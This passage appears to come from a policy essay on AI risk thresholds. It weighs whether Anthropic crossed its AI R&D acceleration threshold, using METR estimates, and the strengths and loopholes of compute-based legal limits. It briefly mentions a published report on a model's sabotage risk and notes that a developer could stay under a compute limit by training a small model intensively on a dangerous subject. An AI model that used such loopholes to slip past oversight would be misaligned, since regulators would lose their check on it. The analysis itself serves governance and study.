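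If the July models had crossed the threshold, the determination was almost four months late. At the doubled pace in Anthropic's example, effective compute grows fourfold in 3.8 months, so the delay would have been about as long as one of the old testing intervals. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the independent researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, while METR estimated roughly 2.

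The warning may not have been late, though. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's range for the true speed-up as 1.3 to 3, and a figure near the bottom would mean Anthropic had not crossed the threshold. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) argued from METR's findings that it already had. But outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this drawback and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

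The definition also changed. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that the threshold meant a doubling of progress in capabilities, not of researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes. Anyone comparing the company's verdicts from different months has to apply one definition to all of them. Skill frequencies would have helped little here, because the threshold concerns the overall rate of progress rather than the arrival of a particular rare skill.

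A developer can ease the tradeoff between late warnings and false alarms by requiring stronger evidence for more disruptive responses. A 5 percent chance may justify writing a test and starting work on a safeguard, while a long pause in training should require a higher probability. Anthropic did something like this in February 2026. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but was finding this harder to rule out with confidence. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, so that safety would not depend on that one judgement. Frequency estimates are probably good enough to prompt small preparations, such as writing a test. With errors of a thousandfold or more in compute, they are not good enough to justify a pause, and dropping a safeguard would require even better estimates.

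### Compute thresholds

Some laws base their thresholds on training compute rather than on forecasts of particular capabilities. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's law on frontier AI applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer knows roughly how much compute a run will take before it starts, and a regulator can check the figure without agreeing on what counts as dangerous. The threshold also covers capabilities that nobody has thought to test for, which none of the forecasting methods do, and it spares small developers the cost of a full risk assessment.

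The quantization model offers some support for using training compute as a first filter, since it predicts that models trained with less compute learn fewer rare skills. At 20 training tokens per parameter, 10^25 operations is enough for about 5.8 trillion tokens. If a skill must come up 1,000 times in training to be learned, a model trained on that many tokens can learn skills that help with only about one prediction in 6 billion. At 10^26 operations, it can learn skills that help with about one in 18 billion.

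The two legal limits differ tenfold in compute but only 3.2-fold in the frequency of the rarest skills that a model trained at each limit could learn. Since estimates of p and τ can each be wrong by a factor of ten, a legislator can't use the theory to decide which limit is better.

The case against compute thresholds has grown stronger as progress has come to depend more on factors other than compute. METR found that scores on a general capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast at Anthropic since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A developer that tested at every fourfold increase in raw compute would have tested as often as before, while its models improved about twice as much between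 tests.

Effective compute is meant to solve this by accounting for better algorithms. But to measure it, the developer has to compare how well models perform, usually by their average loss or average score, and a rare skill can appear without changing either.

A compute total also counts a million operations of training on web text the same as a million of practising break-ins. A developer could therefore stay below a limit with a small model trained intensively on one dangerous subject. The total excludes the longer reasoning, repeated attempts and tools that users can add after training.

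Compute is therefore a sensible basis for deciding which developers must test their models and report the results, because it is the only trigger discussed here that anyone can measure before a model exists. It is a poor basis for deciding that a model is safe, since a regulator relying on it alone would miss most of the ways a model below the limit can acquire a dangerous skill.
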